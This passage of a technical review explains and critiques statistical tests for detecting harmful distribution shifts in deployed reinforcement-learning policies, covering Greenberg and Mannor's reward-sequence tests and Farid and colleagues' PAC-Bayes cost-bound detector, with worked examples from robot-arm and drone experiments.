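where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The second term does not depend on the data, and the first depends on them only through a weighted sum of the rewards:

$$s = W X, \qquad W = \mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}$$

The uniform degradation test (UDT) raises an alarm when $s$ falls below a threshold. Each step's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix. The weights do not depend on the size of the drop, $\varepsilon$, so the same test is optimal for any $\varepsilon$, as long as the rewards are normally distributed and the drop is uniform across steps.

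Take an episode with two steps whose rewards are independent, with a variance of 1 at the first step and 100 at the second. The weights are 1 and 0.01. Suppose both expected rewards drop by 1. The plain total falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall amounts to only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor define the asymptotic power gain $G^2$ as the square of the ratio between these two standardised falls. The formula uses the sum of all entries of $\Sigma_0^{-1}$ and the sum of all entries of $\Sigma_0$:

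$$G^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\Sigma_0^{-1}\bigr)_{ij}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\Sigma_0\bigr)_{ij}\Bigr) = \frac{1.01 \times 101}{4} \approx 25.5$$

The plain total therefore needs about 25.5 times as many episodes as the weighted sum to reach the same power. With normally distributed rewards and a significance level of 5 percent, the weighted sum needs 7 episodes to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, while the plain total needs 157.

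Additional data can even make the plain total less sensitive. After the first step, a drop of 1 is one standard deviation. Adding the noisy second step reduces this to 0.2 standard deviations, and it takes 26 episodes for the plain total to regain the sensitivity it had after one step. Greenberg and Mannor found the same effect in HalfCheetah, where the noisiest rewards came late in the episode. In some scenarios, three standard tests detected a change more often from the first 100 steps than from ten episodes of 1,000 steps each.

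If the rewards are not normal, UDT may no longer be the best possible test. For a uniform drop, however, it is still at least as powerful as a test of the plain mean when the number of episodes is large. For a drop of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, the power of the two tests approaches

$$\underbrace{\Phi\left(q_\alpha + \frac{\varepsilon T}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0\mathbf{1}}}\right)}_{\text{plain mean}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\Phi\left(q_\alpha + \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)}_{\text{UDT}}$$

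as $K$ grows. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $q_\alpha$ is its $\alpha$-quantile, which is −1.645 for a significance level of 5 percent. The proof applies the central limit theorem to whole episodes, so the rewards within an episode can have any distribution with a finite, invertible covariance matrix.

UDT improves on the plain mean only if the weights differ. Greenberg and Mannor also state that the gain grows as the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_0$ become more unequal, which is often but not always true. For example, two rewards with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, but both receive the same weight, so $G^2$ is exactly 1.

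### Partial and mixed tests

Some changes lower the reward only at certain steps. In HalfCheetah, some changes to gravity, mass or the penalty for applying force reduced the reward fairly evenly, while others reduced it mostly in one part of the episode. The partial degradation test (PDT) assumes that the reward has dropped at a fraction $p$ of the steps, without specifying which ones.

An exact likelihood-ratio test would have to consider every possible set of affected steps. If 36 out of 40 steps are affected, there are 91,390 such sets. To avoid this search, PDT multiplies the deviations $X-\mu$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, adds up the results for each step across episodes, and sums only the lowest $pT$ values. In the experiments $p$ was 0.9, so with 40 steps PDT discarded the four highest values.

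Greenberg and Mannor prove that PDT's power is within $O(\varepsilon)$ of the maximum, so for small drops the shortfall is at most proportional to the size of the drop, $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is weak because, for small drops, even the best test's power exceeds its false alarm rate by an amount at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. A test that ignored the rewards and raised alarms at random would satisfy the same bound, so the evidence for PDT comes mainly from the experiments.

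The mixed degradation test (MDT) runs three tests (PDT, a test of the plain mean, and Hotelling's test) and raises an alarm if any of them gives a low enough p-value. Hotelling's test uses the Mahalanobis distance between the average recent episode and the average reference episode, so it responds to higher rewards as well as lower ones. The paper's appendix describes a version of MDT without Hotelling's test.

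### Setting the false alarm rate

An online monitor repeats its test many times, so each test needs a strict threshold. In the HalfCheetah experiments, the monitor ran 40 times per episode for 50 episodes. Each time, it tested the rewards from about the last 5 episodes and again from about the last 50, for 4,000 tests in total. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, would divide the permitted false alarm rate of 5 percent by 4,000. The resulting threshold would be much too strict, because successive tests use mostly the same rewards and tend to give the same result.

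Greenberg and Mannor instead find the threshold with a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial datasets by drawing from a real one with replacement. Drawing individual rewards would destroy the correlations between steps, so their procedure draws whole episodes. They call it BFAR, for "bootstrap for false alarm rate control". In HalfCheetah, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 episodes at random from the reference data and join them into one sequence. The first 50 provide the history for the longer lookback period, and the other 50 represent the period of monitoring.
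2. Run both tests at each of the 2,000 test points in the monitoring period, including those in the middle of an episode.
3. Record the lowest p-value from the whole sequence.
4. Repeat these steps many times with new random draws.
5. Set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the recorded p-values.

About 5 percent of the simulated sequences then contain a false alarm. The procedure can also include several test statistics at once, which is how MDT gets its threshold.

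The individual p-values come from a second bootstrap, which draws $B$ samples of the required length from the reference data, ending with part of an episode if necessary, and counts how many have a statistic at or below the observed one. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by $B+1$. With 999 samples, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.001. If more than 5 percent of the simulated sequences reach that minimum, the threshold is also 0.001, and no p-value can fall below it. The operator then has to draw more samples or accept more false alarms.

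BFAR took about 30 minutes for each environment and statistic on one processor core. It has to run only once, before deployment.

The 5 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to a period of fixed length, 50 episodes in HalfCheetah. If the monitor runs for ten such periods, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent, assuming the periods are independent. The guarantee for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas holds however long the monitor runs.

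BFAR also assumes that episodes are independent. Suppose a drone makes ten flights a day, its returns are normally distributed, and the day's weather accounts for half of their variance. If a threshold on the average return has a false alarm rate of 5 percent for ten independent flights, its rate rises to about 24 percent for ten flights on the same day. Resampling individual flights hides this problem because it mixes flights from different days.

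### Experiments

Greenberg and Mannor trained a policy in each of three simulated environments: Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. In Pendulum, the policy has to keep a pole pointing upwards, and in Humanoid, a simulated person has to walk without falling.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
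| Monitored episodes per block | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Lookback periods, in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Tests per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |

Each scenario had 100 blocks of monitored episodes. Ordinary episodes preceded each block, so the lookback period initially contained rewards from before the change. The tests used rewards averaged over short intervals. In HalfCheetah, averaging reduced the covariance matrix from 1,000 rows to 40, which made it easier to estimate.

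The experiments compared UDT, PDT and MDT with the plain mean, Hotelling's test and CUSUM, a widely used method that keeps a running total of how far the rewards fall short of their expected level. BFAR set the thresholds for all six tests. When nothing had changed, their false alarm rates were all close to the target of 5 percent. Each rate was estimated from only 100 blocks, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points.

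The new tests did best when the researchers increased the control cost, a penalty for applying force that is normally a small part of the reward. In all three environments, the tests raised an alarm in all 100 blocks, usually within a few episodes. They did equally well when the researchers added random noise to the actions in Pendulum. The three standard tests had very low detection rates in these cases. In Pendulum, the plain mean did not detect even a tripling of the control cost.

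The noise in Pendulum's rewards helps explain this failure. The variance at one step can be up to 100,000 times the variance at another, probably because the pole starts in a random position but the reward is almost the same in every episode once the pole is upright. In a two-step episode with variances of 1 and 100,000, $G^2$ would be about 25,000.

The two lookback periods were useful for changes of different sizes. In HalfCheetah, the monitor quickly detected a 30 percent increase in control cost with the short period, but it needed the long period to detect a 10 percent increase.

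UDT is especially well suited to detecting a higher control cost. The policy does not observe this cost, so it acts exactly as before and only the score changes. The reward drops at every step where the policy applies force, which is close to the uniform drop UDT assumes. An operator who changes the scoring rule would not need a detector, but an unnoticed rise in energy prices could have a similar effect.

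Changes to the physics were harder to detect. PDT detected increased gravity in HalfCheetah better than UDT because it can ignore some steps. Lengthening the pole in Pendulum lowered some rewards but slightly raised the heavily weighted ones. UDT was unsuited to this change, and PDT could not compensate for the extreme differences in weight. MDT was the only test that gave at least reasonable results in every scenario, and it was never far behind the best of the three tests it combines.

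The tests do not always need thousands of reference episodes. When the researchers repeated some of the offline HalfCheetah tests with smaller reference sets, 300 episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably, and 100 gave similar power in the two altered scenarios they examined. A drone that flies ten times a day would still need a month to record 300 flights.

### Alarms when the total reward rises

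A detector that uses rewards does not necessarily detect a drop in performance. Suppose that a change lowers the first reward in the two-step episode by 1 and raises the second by 10. The total rises by 9, but the weighted sum changes by

$$1 \times (-1) + 0.01 \times 10 = -0.9$$

If the rewards are normal and the significance level is 5 percent, UDT has about an 88 percent chance of raising an alarm after ten such episodes. The reverse change raises the first reward by 1 and lowers the second by 10. The total reward falls by 9 per episode, but the weighted sum rises by 0.9, so UDT has almost no chance of raising an alarm. A test of the unweighted total would have an 88 percent chance of detecting this loss.

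Both errors result from assuming that rewards drop uniformly. The weighted sum gives the most precise estimate of a uniform drop, but the estimate may have the wrong sign when the changes are not uniform. For example, when the first reward falls by 1 and the second rises by 10, UDT's statistic implies a drop of about 0.9 per step, although the average reward has risen by 4.5 per step.

Correlations between rewards can worsen the problem by producing negative weights. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the weights become about 4.8 and −0.4. A higher reward at the second step would then move the statistic towards an alarm even if the first reward had not changed.

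Greenberg and Mannor observed such an alarm in Pendulum. When they shortened the pole, the heavily weighted rewards fell, and their tests detected this even when the average reward rose. They present this sensitivity as an advantage because it lets an operator detect slight changes in the environment before they grow and cause damage.

If a shift is harmful only when it lowers the expected return, these are false alarms. The policy is collecting more reward than before, and a fallback would interrupt it for no reason. An early warning is easier to justify if the change is likely to continue. A worn bearing might first reduce the reward slightly at a step where it hardly ever varies, long before the total return falls. But the pole kept its new length throughout each block, so the experiment cannot show whether the alarm would have come before any loss. To find out, researchers could shorten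 the pole gradually and check whether the alarm comes before the return starts to fall, and by how long.

The early-warning argument also makes a reward-based test less distinctive, since a density-based detector can give early warnings too. UDT still has a narrower advantage, because it responds only to changes that affect the rewards in some way.

BFAR does not prevent alarms after harmless changes, because its false alarm limit applies only while the environment stays the same. Even for a test of the plain mean, a change that doubles the variance of normally distributed returns but leaves their average unchanged raises the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 12 percent. MDT includes the plain mean, which helps it detect losses that UDT would miss, but it still raises an alarm whenever one of its other tests does.

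Greenberg and Mannor suggest that future tests could allow a small degradation. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) takes this approach with classifiers that continue to adapt after deployment. Its alarm is meant to go off when the expected loss rises beyond a tolerance the user chooses. The false alarm guarantee holds as long as performance has not degraded, including when a shift is harmless. A similar guarantee for a policy would limit alarms like the one for the shortened pole.

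### Delay

Even a test that measures harm correctly may be slow, because losses have to accumulate before they stand out from the noise. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) compared reward with a measure of the interaction between agent and environment, calculated from individual transitions. Across 168 trials in which the researchers disturbed the system, the median detection delay was 42 observation windows for the interaction measure and 184 for reward.

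The paper attributes the difference to reward combining effects over whole episodes. Greenberg and Mannor designed UDT to avoid that delay, but the comparison did not include their test. It used a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a measure moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level in either direction. The paper also measured delays from the start of each disturbance, whether or not the reward had fallen by then. The result is therefore evidence against simple monitoring of episode rewards, but it does not show how UDT would compare.

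### What the reward has to measure

All of these tests need the reward while the policy is in use. A simulator calculates it automatically, but a deployed system has to measure it. In a summary of the work, Greenberg gives autonomous driving and automatic insulin injection as examples of tasks where a policy should stay fixed after testing. After an alarm, a human driver could take control or the patient could see a doctor. In both cases, someone would have to decide which measurements make up the reward before the tests could run.

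The measurements used to calculate reward should also stay reliable when the policy fails. Suppose a drone's reward depends on its clearance from obstacles, which it calculates from the same depth camera that the policy uses. If the lens fogs up and hides a wall, the policy may steer towards the wall while the measured reward stays high. Measuring clearance with a separate sensor would make this failure less likely.

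*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that its monitor for robot policies receives correct information after each episode about whether the robot succeeded. The monitor uses these outcomes to improve its predictions of failure. The paper counts false alarms only on successful episodes, whether or not conditions have changed, so an alarm after a harmless change counts as an error.

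A correctly measured reward may still not reflect what the operator cares about. Designers often choose training rewards that make a task easier to learn, such as the sum of eleven terms that Dutta and colleagues used for their drone. A gain in one term can hide a loss in another. If a drone gains 5 points for speed and loses 3 for clearance, its return rises by 2, although the operator may consider the flight less safe.

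Greenberg and Mannor point out that their tests work with any signal recorded over repeated episodes, so a drone's operator could monitor clearance alone instead of the training reward. The tests can also treat several signals as one longer sequence, but the number of covariances to estimate then grows with the square of the number of signals.

Finally, the reference episodes must show acceptable performance, because the tests only detect whether rewards have fallen since then. If the drone crashed in a third of its reference flights and keeps crashing at that rate, it will trigger no more alarms than BFAR allows. Farid and colleagues instead compare new costs with a guaranteed bound.

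## Testing whether cost exceeds a guaranteed bound

The average cost of a policy's training rollouts only estimates how well it normally performs. Farid and colleagues instead use a guaranteed bound, an upper limit on the expected training cost that holds with a known probability. Their detector raises an alarm when the average cost of a few new rollouts exceeds the bound by more than chance can plausibly explain.

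*Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2021) introduced the method with a detector that either raised an alarm or did not. A longer journal version, published in 2025 with Divyanshu Pachisia as a fourth author, gives the detector three possible outputs and adds experiments on a real robot arm.

### A bound on the expected training cost

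A policy usually does better in its training environments than in new ones from the same distribution, because training selected it for its results in those environments. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 policies in ten environments, and every policy has a true crash rate of 50 percent. By luck alone, about ten will crash at most once. If the designer picks one of these, its average training cost will be 0.1 or less, but its expected cost is still 0.5.

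PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory adds an allowance for this effect. It applies to training methods that choose a probability distribution over policies, such as a normal distribution for each weight of a neural network. The designer fixes a prior distribution $P_0$ before looking at the training environments. Training turns the prior into a posterior distribution $P$, from which the designer draws the final policy. The further the posterior is from the prior, the more it may have adapted to the particular training environments, so the larger the allowance has to be.

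Let $C_S(\pi)$ be the policy's average cost over $m$ training environments, with every cost between 0 and 1. The bound used by Farid and colleagues is

$$\overline{C}_\delta(\pi, S) = C_S(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\dfrac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

The policy's expected training cost $C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ is at or below this value with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The probability covers two random choices, the draw of the training environments and the draw of the policy from the posterior. The term $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how far the posterior has moved:

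$$D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) = \ln \int \frac{P(\pi)^2}{P_0(\pi)}\,d\pi$$

If training shifts the mean of one normally distributed weight by one standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged, the divergence is 1. Divergences add across independent weights, so 100 such weights give a divergence of 100. With 10,000 training environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance is 0.078. The allowance would be 0.033 if the posterior were the same as the prior.

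The training algorithm minimises the whole bound, so it moves a weight only if this reduces the cost by more than it increases the allowance. A good prior helps because the posterior then does not have to move as far, but the prior must not depend on the environments used to calculate the bound. The researchers therefore used two sets of 10,000 obstacle fields for the drone. They simulated every manoeuvre in every field of the first set and trained the prior to favour manoeuvres that kept well clear of obstacles. They used the second set to train the posterior and calculate the bound.

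For the drone, gradient descent could minimise the bound. For a robot arm, the cost depended on the policy's weights through a simulator, so gradients could not be calculated directly. Evolutionary strategies replaced gradient descent in that case. They try random variations of the policy and shift the distribution over policies towards those that score better.

### Why a single policy needs its own bound

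A classical PAC-Bayes bound limits the average expected cost of the policies in the posterior. Suppose nine tenths of them have an expected cost of 0.05 and the rest have an expected cost of 0.55. The average is 0.10, so a bound of 0.12 would hold. But if the designer drew one of the high-cost policies, its expected cost would far exceed the bound even without a shift, and the detector would raise false alarms.

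A deployed robot runs only once in each environment, so Farid and colleagues rule out running many policies from the posterior there and comparing their average cost with a bound on average cost. They need a derandomized, or disintegrated, bound, which covers the one policy that the designer drew. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces such bounds to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007. The drone's bound uses the version in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021), by Viallard and colleagues.

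The derandomized bound is looser because its guarantee is stronger. The classical formula has $\delta$ in place of $(\delta/2)^3$ and measures the posterior's distance from the prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With 500 training environments, $\delta = 0.01$ and a posterior equal to the prior, the allowance is 0.092 for the classical bound and 0.140 for the derandomized one.

### The p-value test

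After deployment, the operator runs the policy in $n$ new environments and calculates its average cost, $C_{S'}(\pi)$. The null hypothesis is that the expected cost has not risen, so $C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi) \le C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$. The test uses the amount by which the average exceeds the bound:

$$\tau = \max\left(C_{S'}(\pi) - \overline{C}_\delta(\pi, S),\ 0\right)$$

Farid and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the p-value is no higher than

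$$\exp(-2n\tau^2)$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For independent costs between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ costs exceeds its expected value by $\tau$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2n\tau^2)$. If the null hypothesis is true and the bound holds, the expected cost in the new environments is below the bound. An average that exceeds the bound by $\tau$ or more therefore exceeds its expected value by at least $\tau$, which happens with probability at most $\exp(-2n\tau^2)$.

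The detector raises an alarm if $\exp(-2n\tau^2)$ is at or below the significance level $\alpha$. A single rollout cannot trigger an alarm at the 5 percent level, because even a cost of 1 against a bound of 0 gives $\exp(-2)$, or about 0.135.

### The confidence-interval test

The second test estimates how much the expected cost has risen. It subtracts a margin for chance, $\gamma$, from the average cost and compares the result with the bound:

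$$\Delta C = C_{S'}(\pi) - \gamma - \overline{C}_\delta(\pi, S), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

The true rise in expected cost is at least $\Delta C$ with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the training bound is wrong and $\delta'$ is the permitted chance that the new rollouts are misleading. The detector raises an alarm if $\Delta C$ is positive.

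Farid and colleagues found that the two tests performed similarly, which follows from the formulas. $\exp(-2n\tau^2)$ falls to $\delta'$ exactly when $\tau$ reaches $\gamma$, so if the user sets $\alpha$ equal to $\delta'$, the two tests raise the same alarms except when the average cost equals the threshold. The interval test also gives a lower limit on the harm, which may help an operator decide how to respond.

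### An example with ten rollouts

Suppose a robot arm has a cost bound of 0.1, calculated with $\delta = 0.01$. The cost is 1 if the arm fails to pick up an object and 0 if it succeeds. The operator tests the arm on ten objects at a new site. The p-value test uses a significance level of 0.05. The interval test has a total error of 0.05, split into $\delta = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 0.04$, so its margin $\gamma$ is 0.401.

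| Failures in ten | Limit on the p-value | $\Delta C$ | p-value test | Interval test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.449 | −0.201 | no alarm | no alarm |
| 4 | 0.165 | −0.101 | no alarm | no alarm |
| 5 | 0.041 | −0.001 | alarm | no alarm |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.099 | alarm | alarm |

The p-value test needs five failures and the interval test needs six. The p-value test allows a 5 percent chance of misleading rollouts on top of the 1 percent chance of a wrong bound, whereas the interval test limits the two combined to 5 percent. At a significance level of 0.04, the p-value test would also need six failures.

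Neither test is sensitive with so few rollouts. The next table shows the probability of an alarm for several true failure rates, and includes an exact binomial test against a failure rate of 0.1. At the 5 percent level, that test needs only four failures to raise an alarm.

| True failure rate | p-value test (5 or more) | Interval test (6 or more) | Exact test (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
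| 0.3 | 15% | 5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 85% | 99% |

If the failure rate has risen to 0.3, three times the bound, five or more failures occur only about 15 percent of the time. The p-value test would need about 65 rollouts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise.

Much of the lost sensitivity is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution of costs between 0 and 1. With a true failure rate of 0.1, five or more failures in ten have a probability of 0.16 percent, but the inequality only guarantees that it is below 4.1 percent. A tighter inequality is available that also holds for any costs between 0 and 1. It replaces $2\tau^2$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed average $q$ and the bound $b$:

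$$\text{kl}(q\,\|\,b) = q\ln\frac{q}{b} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-b}$$

For four failures in ten rollouts and a bound of 0.1, this gives a p-value of at most 0.045, which is low enough to raise an alarm at the 5 percent level. The chance of detecting a failure rate of 0.3 would then rise from 15 to 35 percent without more rollouts.

More rollouts do not help detect the shift if the new cost stays below the bound. Suppose the arm's true failure rate was 0.03 in training and has risen to 0.09. Failures are three times as common, but the rate is still below the bound of 0.1, so an alarm becomes less likely as the number of rollouts grows.

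The test on the drone may also miss a large increase in cost. Farid and colleagues reported a bound of 0.222 in the first version of the paper, and in the later version they estimated the expected cost at 0.149 from 50,000 simulated fields held out of training. If both figures describe the same policy, its expected cost could rise by almost half without exceeding the bound. A designer with that many held-out fields could get a much tighter bound, about 0.156 with $\delta = 0.01$, by applying Hoeffding's inequality to them directly. A PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when environments are scarce, because the designer can use the same ones for training and for the guarantee.

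### Three possible outputs

In the later version of the method, the detector also tests for evidence that cost has *not* risen. This requires a lower bound on the expected training cost, $\underline{C}$, which is the average training cost minus an allowance of the same form. The p-value version then has three outputs:

- **OOD:** the average new cost is far enough above the upper bound to reject the hypothesis that the expected cost has not risen.
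- **Within distribution:** the average new cost is far enough below the lower bound to reject the hypothesis that the expected cost has risen.
- **Unknown:** neither result is strong enough.

The interval version works the same way, with a margin on each side. A test set can never be both OOD and within distribution, because its average cost cannot be both above the upper bound and below the lower bound.

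When a policy already performs well, the detector needs many rollouts to return "within distribution". In the arm example, the lower bound is at most 0.1. Even if it were exactly 0.1, the detector would need 150 rollouts without a failure to return that label at the 5 percent level, so after ten perfect rollouts it returns "unknown".

When Farid and colleagues increased the distance at which the drone's cost starts to rise, the detector returned "within distribution" more often. The change raised the normal cost, so it had more room to fall. In environments where the expected cost was 0.6 lower than in training, the detector returned "within distribution" for more than 95 percent of the test sets.

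They also showed that tolerating more errors makes the test return "unknown" less often. They kept $\delta$ at 0.01 and tried values of $\delta'$ from 0.24 to 0.54 on both sides of the test. In the arm example, a $\delta'$ of 0.54 would reduce the number of failures needed from six to three and raise the chance of detecting a failure rate of 0.3 from 5 to 62 percent. The formal guarantee would then allow false alarms in 55 percent of harmless test sets, but the actual rate would be at most 7 percent if the expected cost stayed within the bound.

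### What the guarantee covers

If the expected cost has not risen, the interval test raises an alarm with probability at most $\delta+\delta'$. This bound does not limit the chance that a given alarm is false, which also depends on how often harmful shifts occur. If a robot never encounters a harmful shift, every alarm is false, however small $\delta+\delta'$ is.

The paper's wording can make this difference unclear. Farid and colleagues wrote in the first version that, when $\Delta C$ is positive, they can claim with confidence $1-\delta-\delta'$ that the test set is OOD. In statistics, "confidence" describes how often a procedure gives correct intervals over many repetitions, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that a particular alarm has probability $1-\delta-\delta'$ of being right. Remark 1 in the later version presents $\delta+\delta'$ as a maximum false positive rate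 that the user can set in advance. That is correct if "false positive rate" means the share of harmless test sets that trigger an alarm, but not if it means the share of alarms that are false.

This kind of misreading is common enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to such mistakes, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that a confidence interval contains the true value, but that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests alone.

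Remark 1 also limits the false negative rate, but a false negative here means returning "within distribution" when the expected cost has risen. Returning "unknown" never counts, so a detector that always did so would satisfy both limits without detecting anything. The method therefore has no guarantee against missed detections if these include every harmful shift that raises no alarm. An operator could treat "unknown" as an alarm, but the arm in the example would then trigger the fallback even after ten perfect rollouts.

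The two parts of the error also behave differently when the operator repeats the test. The risk of a wrong bound, $\delta$, arises once, when the designer trains the policy. If the bound is wrong, it stays wrong for as long as the policy is in use, and ordinary conditions may trigger repeated false alarms. If the bound is correct, each new test set has a chance of at most $\delta'$ of causing a false alarm, and the overall chance of a false alarm grows with each test.

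Farid and colleagues designed the method for a single batch of rollouts and leave continuous operation to future work. The sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas allows repeated checks and can use outcomes that arrive late, for example when someone reviews a flight the next day. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* explains that this test tracks the average risk over all observations since monitoring began. Old data can therefore hide a recent change. If a robot's failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after 100 rollouts, the running average takes about 33 more to reach 0.2. A fresh batch of ten rollouts after the change has a 62 percent chance of triggering the p-value test.

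### Grasping mugs and bowls

In the first experiment, a simulated Franka Panda robot arm must pick up mugs. The policy receives a depth image from an overhead camera and chooses a position and an angle for the gripper. The arm then carries out the grasp without further corrections. The cost is 0 if the arm lifts the mug 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise.

The network also receives ten numbers that influence how it grasps. Farid and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and trained only the distribution of these numbers, using 500 mugs of varying shape and size. They then drew one set from this distribution and used it for all later grasps. They report a cost bound of 0.1 with $\delta = 0.01$.

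That figure cannot come from the formula they give, because with 500 environments and $\delta = 0.01$ the allowance alone is at least 0.14. They may have used a tighter inequality from their proof, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It gives a bound of about 0.1 if the policy failed on 14 of the 500 mugs and the posterior was almost the same as the prior.

The researchers first changed where the mugs stood. In training, each mug stood within a square with sides of 10 cm, and the test squares had sides of 20 to 60 cm. For each square, they tested 20 sets of ten mugs. The evidence for a harmful shift increased steadily with the true rise in expected cost. They also tested these placements on a real arm, except for the largest square, which extended beyond the camera's field of view.

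They then replaced the mugs with bowls in the simulation. Both tests raised an alarm within four bowls, and neither did for new mugs from the training distribution. With a bound of 0.1, three failures in four grasps or two in two are enough for an alarm. The result shows that the policy was very bad at picking up bowls. A detector that compared images with the training data might have flagged the first bowl before the arm moved, but it might also have flagged bowls that the arm could pick up easily.

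### The drone and the confidence scores

In the drone experiments, the researchers compared the cost-based tests with two scores for the network's confidence in its choice of manoeuvre, the maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit. They set each score's threshold to flag 5 percent of the training environments. Each detector then received sets of ten environments, and the confidence detectors used each set's average score. The researchers simulated 2,000 sets for each type of environment.

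The most informative test used a harmless shift. Training fields had nine obstacles and at least one gap wide enough for the drone. The new fields had four randomly placed obstacles, and the expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training. The table shows the share of test sets that each detector flagged, as reported in the two versions of the paper.

| Detector | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
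| Maximum softmax probability | 95.7% | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 50.9% | 98.6% |
| Cost-based tests | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All of these flags are false alarms. The large change in MaxLogit's false-alarm rate suggests that the rate depends on details of the network or experiment, but the cost-based tests had a very low rate both times. In the later version, Farid and colleagues also trained new policies with cost thresholds of 300 and 750 mm. Again, the confidence scores flagged easier environments and the cost-based tests did not.

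When a shift raised the expected cost only slightly, the confidence scores flagged a larger share of the test sets than the cost-based tests did. The researchers acknowledge that their method is conservative for moderate shifts.

This part of the comparison favours the confidence scores because the detectors had different false alarm rates. Both scores flagged more than 5 percent of new test sets from the training distribution, despite their thresholds, while the cost-based tests flagged far fewer than 5 percent. Raising the scores' thresholds would have reduced their false alarms but made them miss more small shifts. The researchers could have measured how much of the scores' advantage was real by setting every detector to the same actual false alarm rate.

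The results are also weak evidence about density-based detectors, because neither score is a density. The scores may be especially poor substitutes for a density with this drone. To train the prior, the researchers taught the network to give similar probabilities to manoeuvres that kept similar distances from the obstacles. The detectors may therefore flag a field with four obstacles simply because the drone has many safe options there.

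Farid and colleagues mention SCOD, the atypicality score based on a network's gradients, but did not test it. They also did not test a Mahalanobis distance or a generative model of the depth images. Depth images of four obstacles look different from those of nine, so these detectors might well have flagged the harmless fields too, but the experiment does not show this.

The paper also does not compare its method with Greenberg and Mannor's reward-sequence test, which would have separated the value of using cost from the value of the PAC-Bayes bound. Greenberg and Mannor's test controls the false alarm rate, although the paper states that no earlier method for reinforcement learning had statistical guarantees on detection. Their test uses bootstrap samples from recorded episodes, whereas the guarantee of the cost-based tests holds for any number of rollouts.

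### Wind and narrower gaps

Farid and colleagues also flew the real drone, a Parrot Swing, ten times in each of several settings. The detectors raised no alarm when there was no wind and the obstacles had the same distribution as in training, even though the flights differed from the simulation in many small ways. They also raised none in easier fields with fewer obstacles.

The researchers then used a fan to create wind of up to about 5 metres per second. The depth image does not show the wind, and each manoeuvre replays fixed control inputs, so the drone does not correct for the wind once it is moving. Both cost-based tests showed stronger evidence of a harmful shift as the wind increased, and both raised an alarm at the highest fan setting.

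A confidence score could not have detected this shift, because the network receives the same image and gives the same output with or without wind. Neither could a density model or SCOD, if it used only that image. A dynamics model, such as the one in PEDM, might have detected the wind without measuring cost, because the drone was not moving as expected, but the experiment did not include one.

The flights through narrower gaps show the method's main weakness. Ten flights gave a p-value of at most 0.19 and a $\Delta C$ of −0.11, so neither test raised an alarm. A p-value limit of 0.19 after ten flights means that the average cost exceeded the bound by about 0.29. With the first version's bound of 0.222, the average cost was about 0.51, more than twice the bound. If the true expected cost was anywhere near that, the tests missed a real violation of the bound. The same average over about 18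 flights would have raised an alarm.

### Failures before the alarm

A cost-based test can raise an alarm only after some rollouts have gone badly. With a bound of 0.222 and ten flights, the p-value test raises an alarm only once the average cost reaches about 0.61. In the first version's cost function, which penalizes distances below 30 cm, this is equivalent to passing within 12 cm of an obstacle on every flight. A laboratory can accept ten such flights with a small drone, but even two failures, as in the grasping example, could be too many for an autonomous car.

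The operator also has to measure the cost. Farid and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a drone can record the smallest distance its depth sensor measured, and a robot arm can check whether it is holding an object. The drone's sensor covers 120 degrees, so the recorded cost leaves out any obstacle outside this view. If wind pushes the drone sideways into a pole that the sensor never detects, the flight may count as a success.

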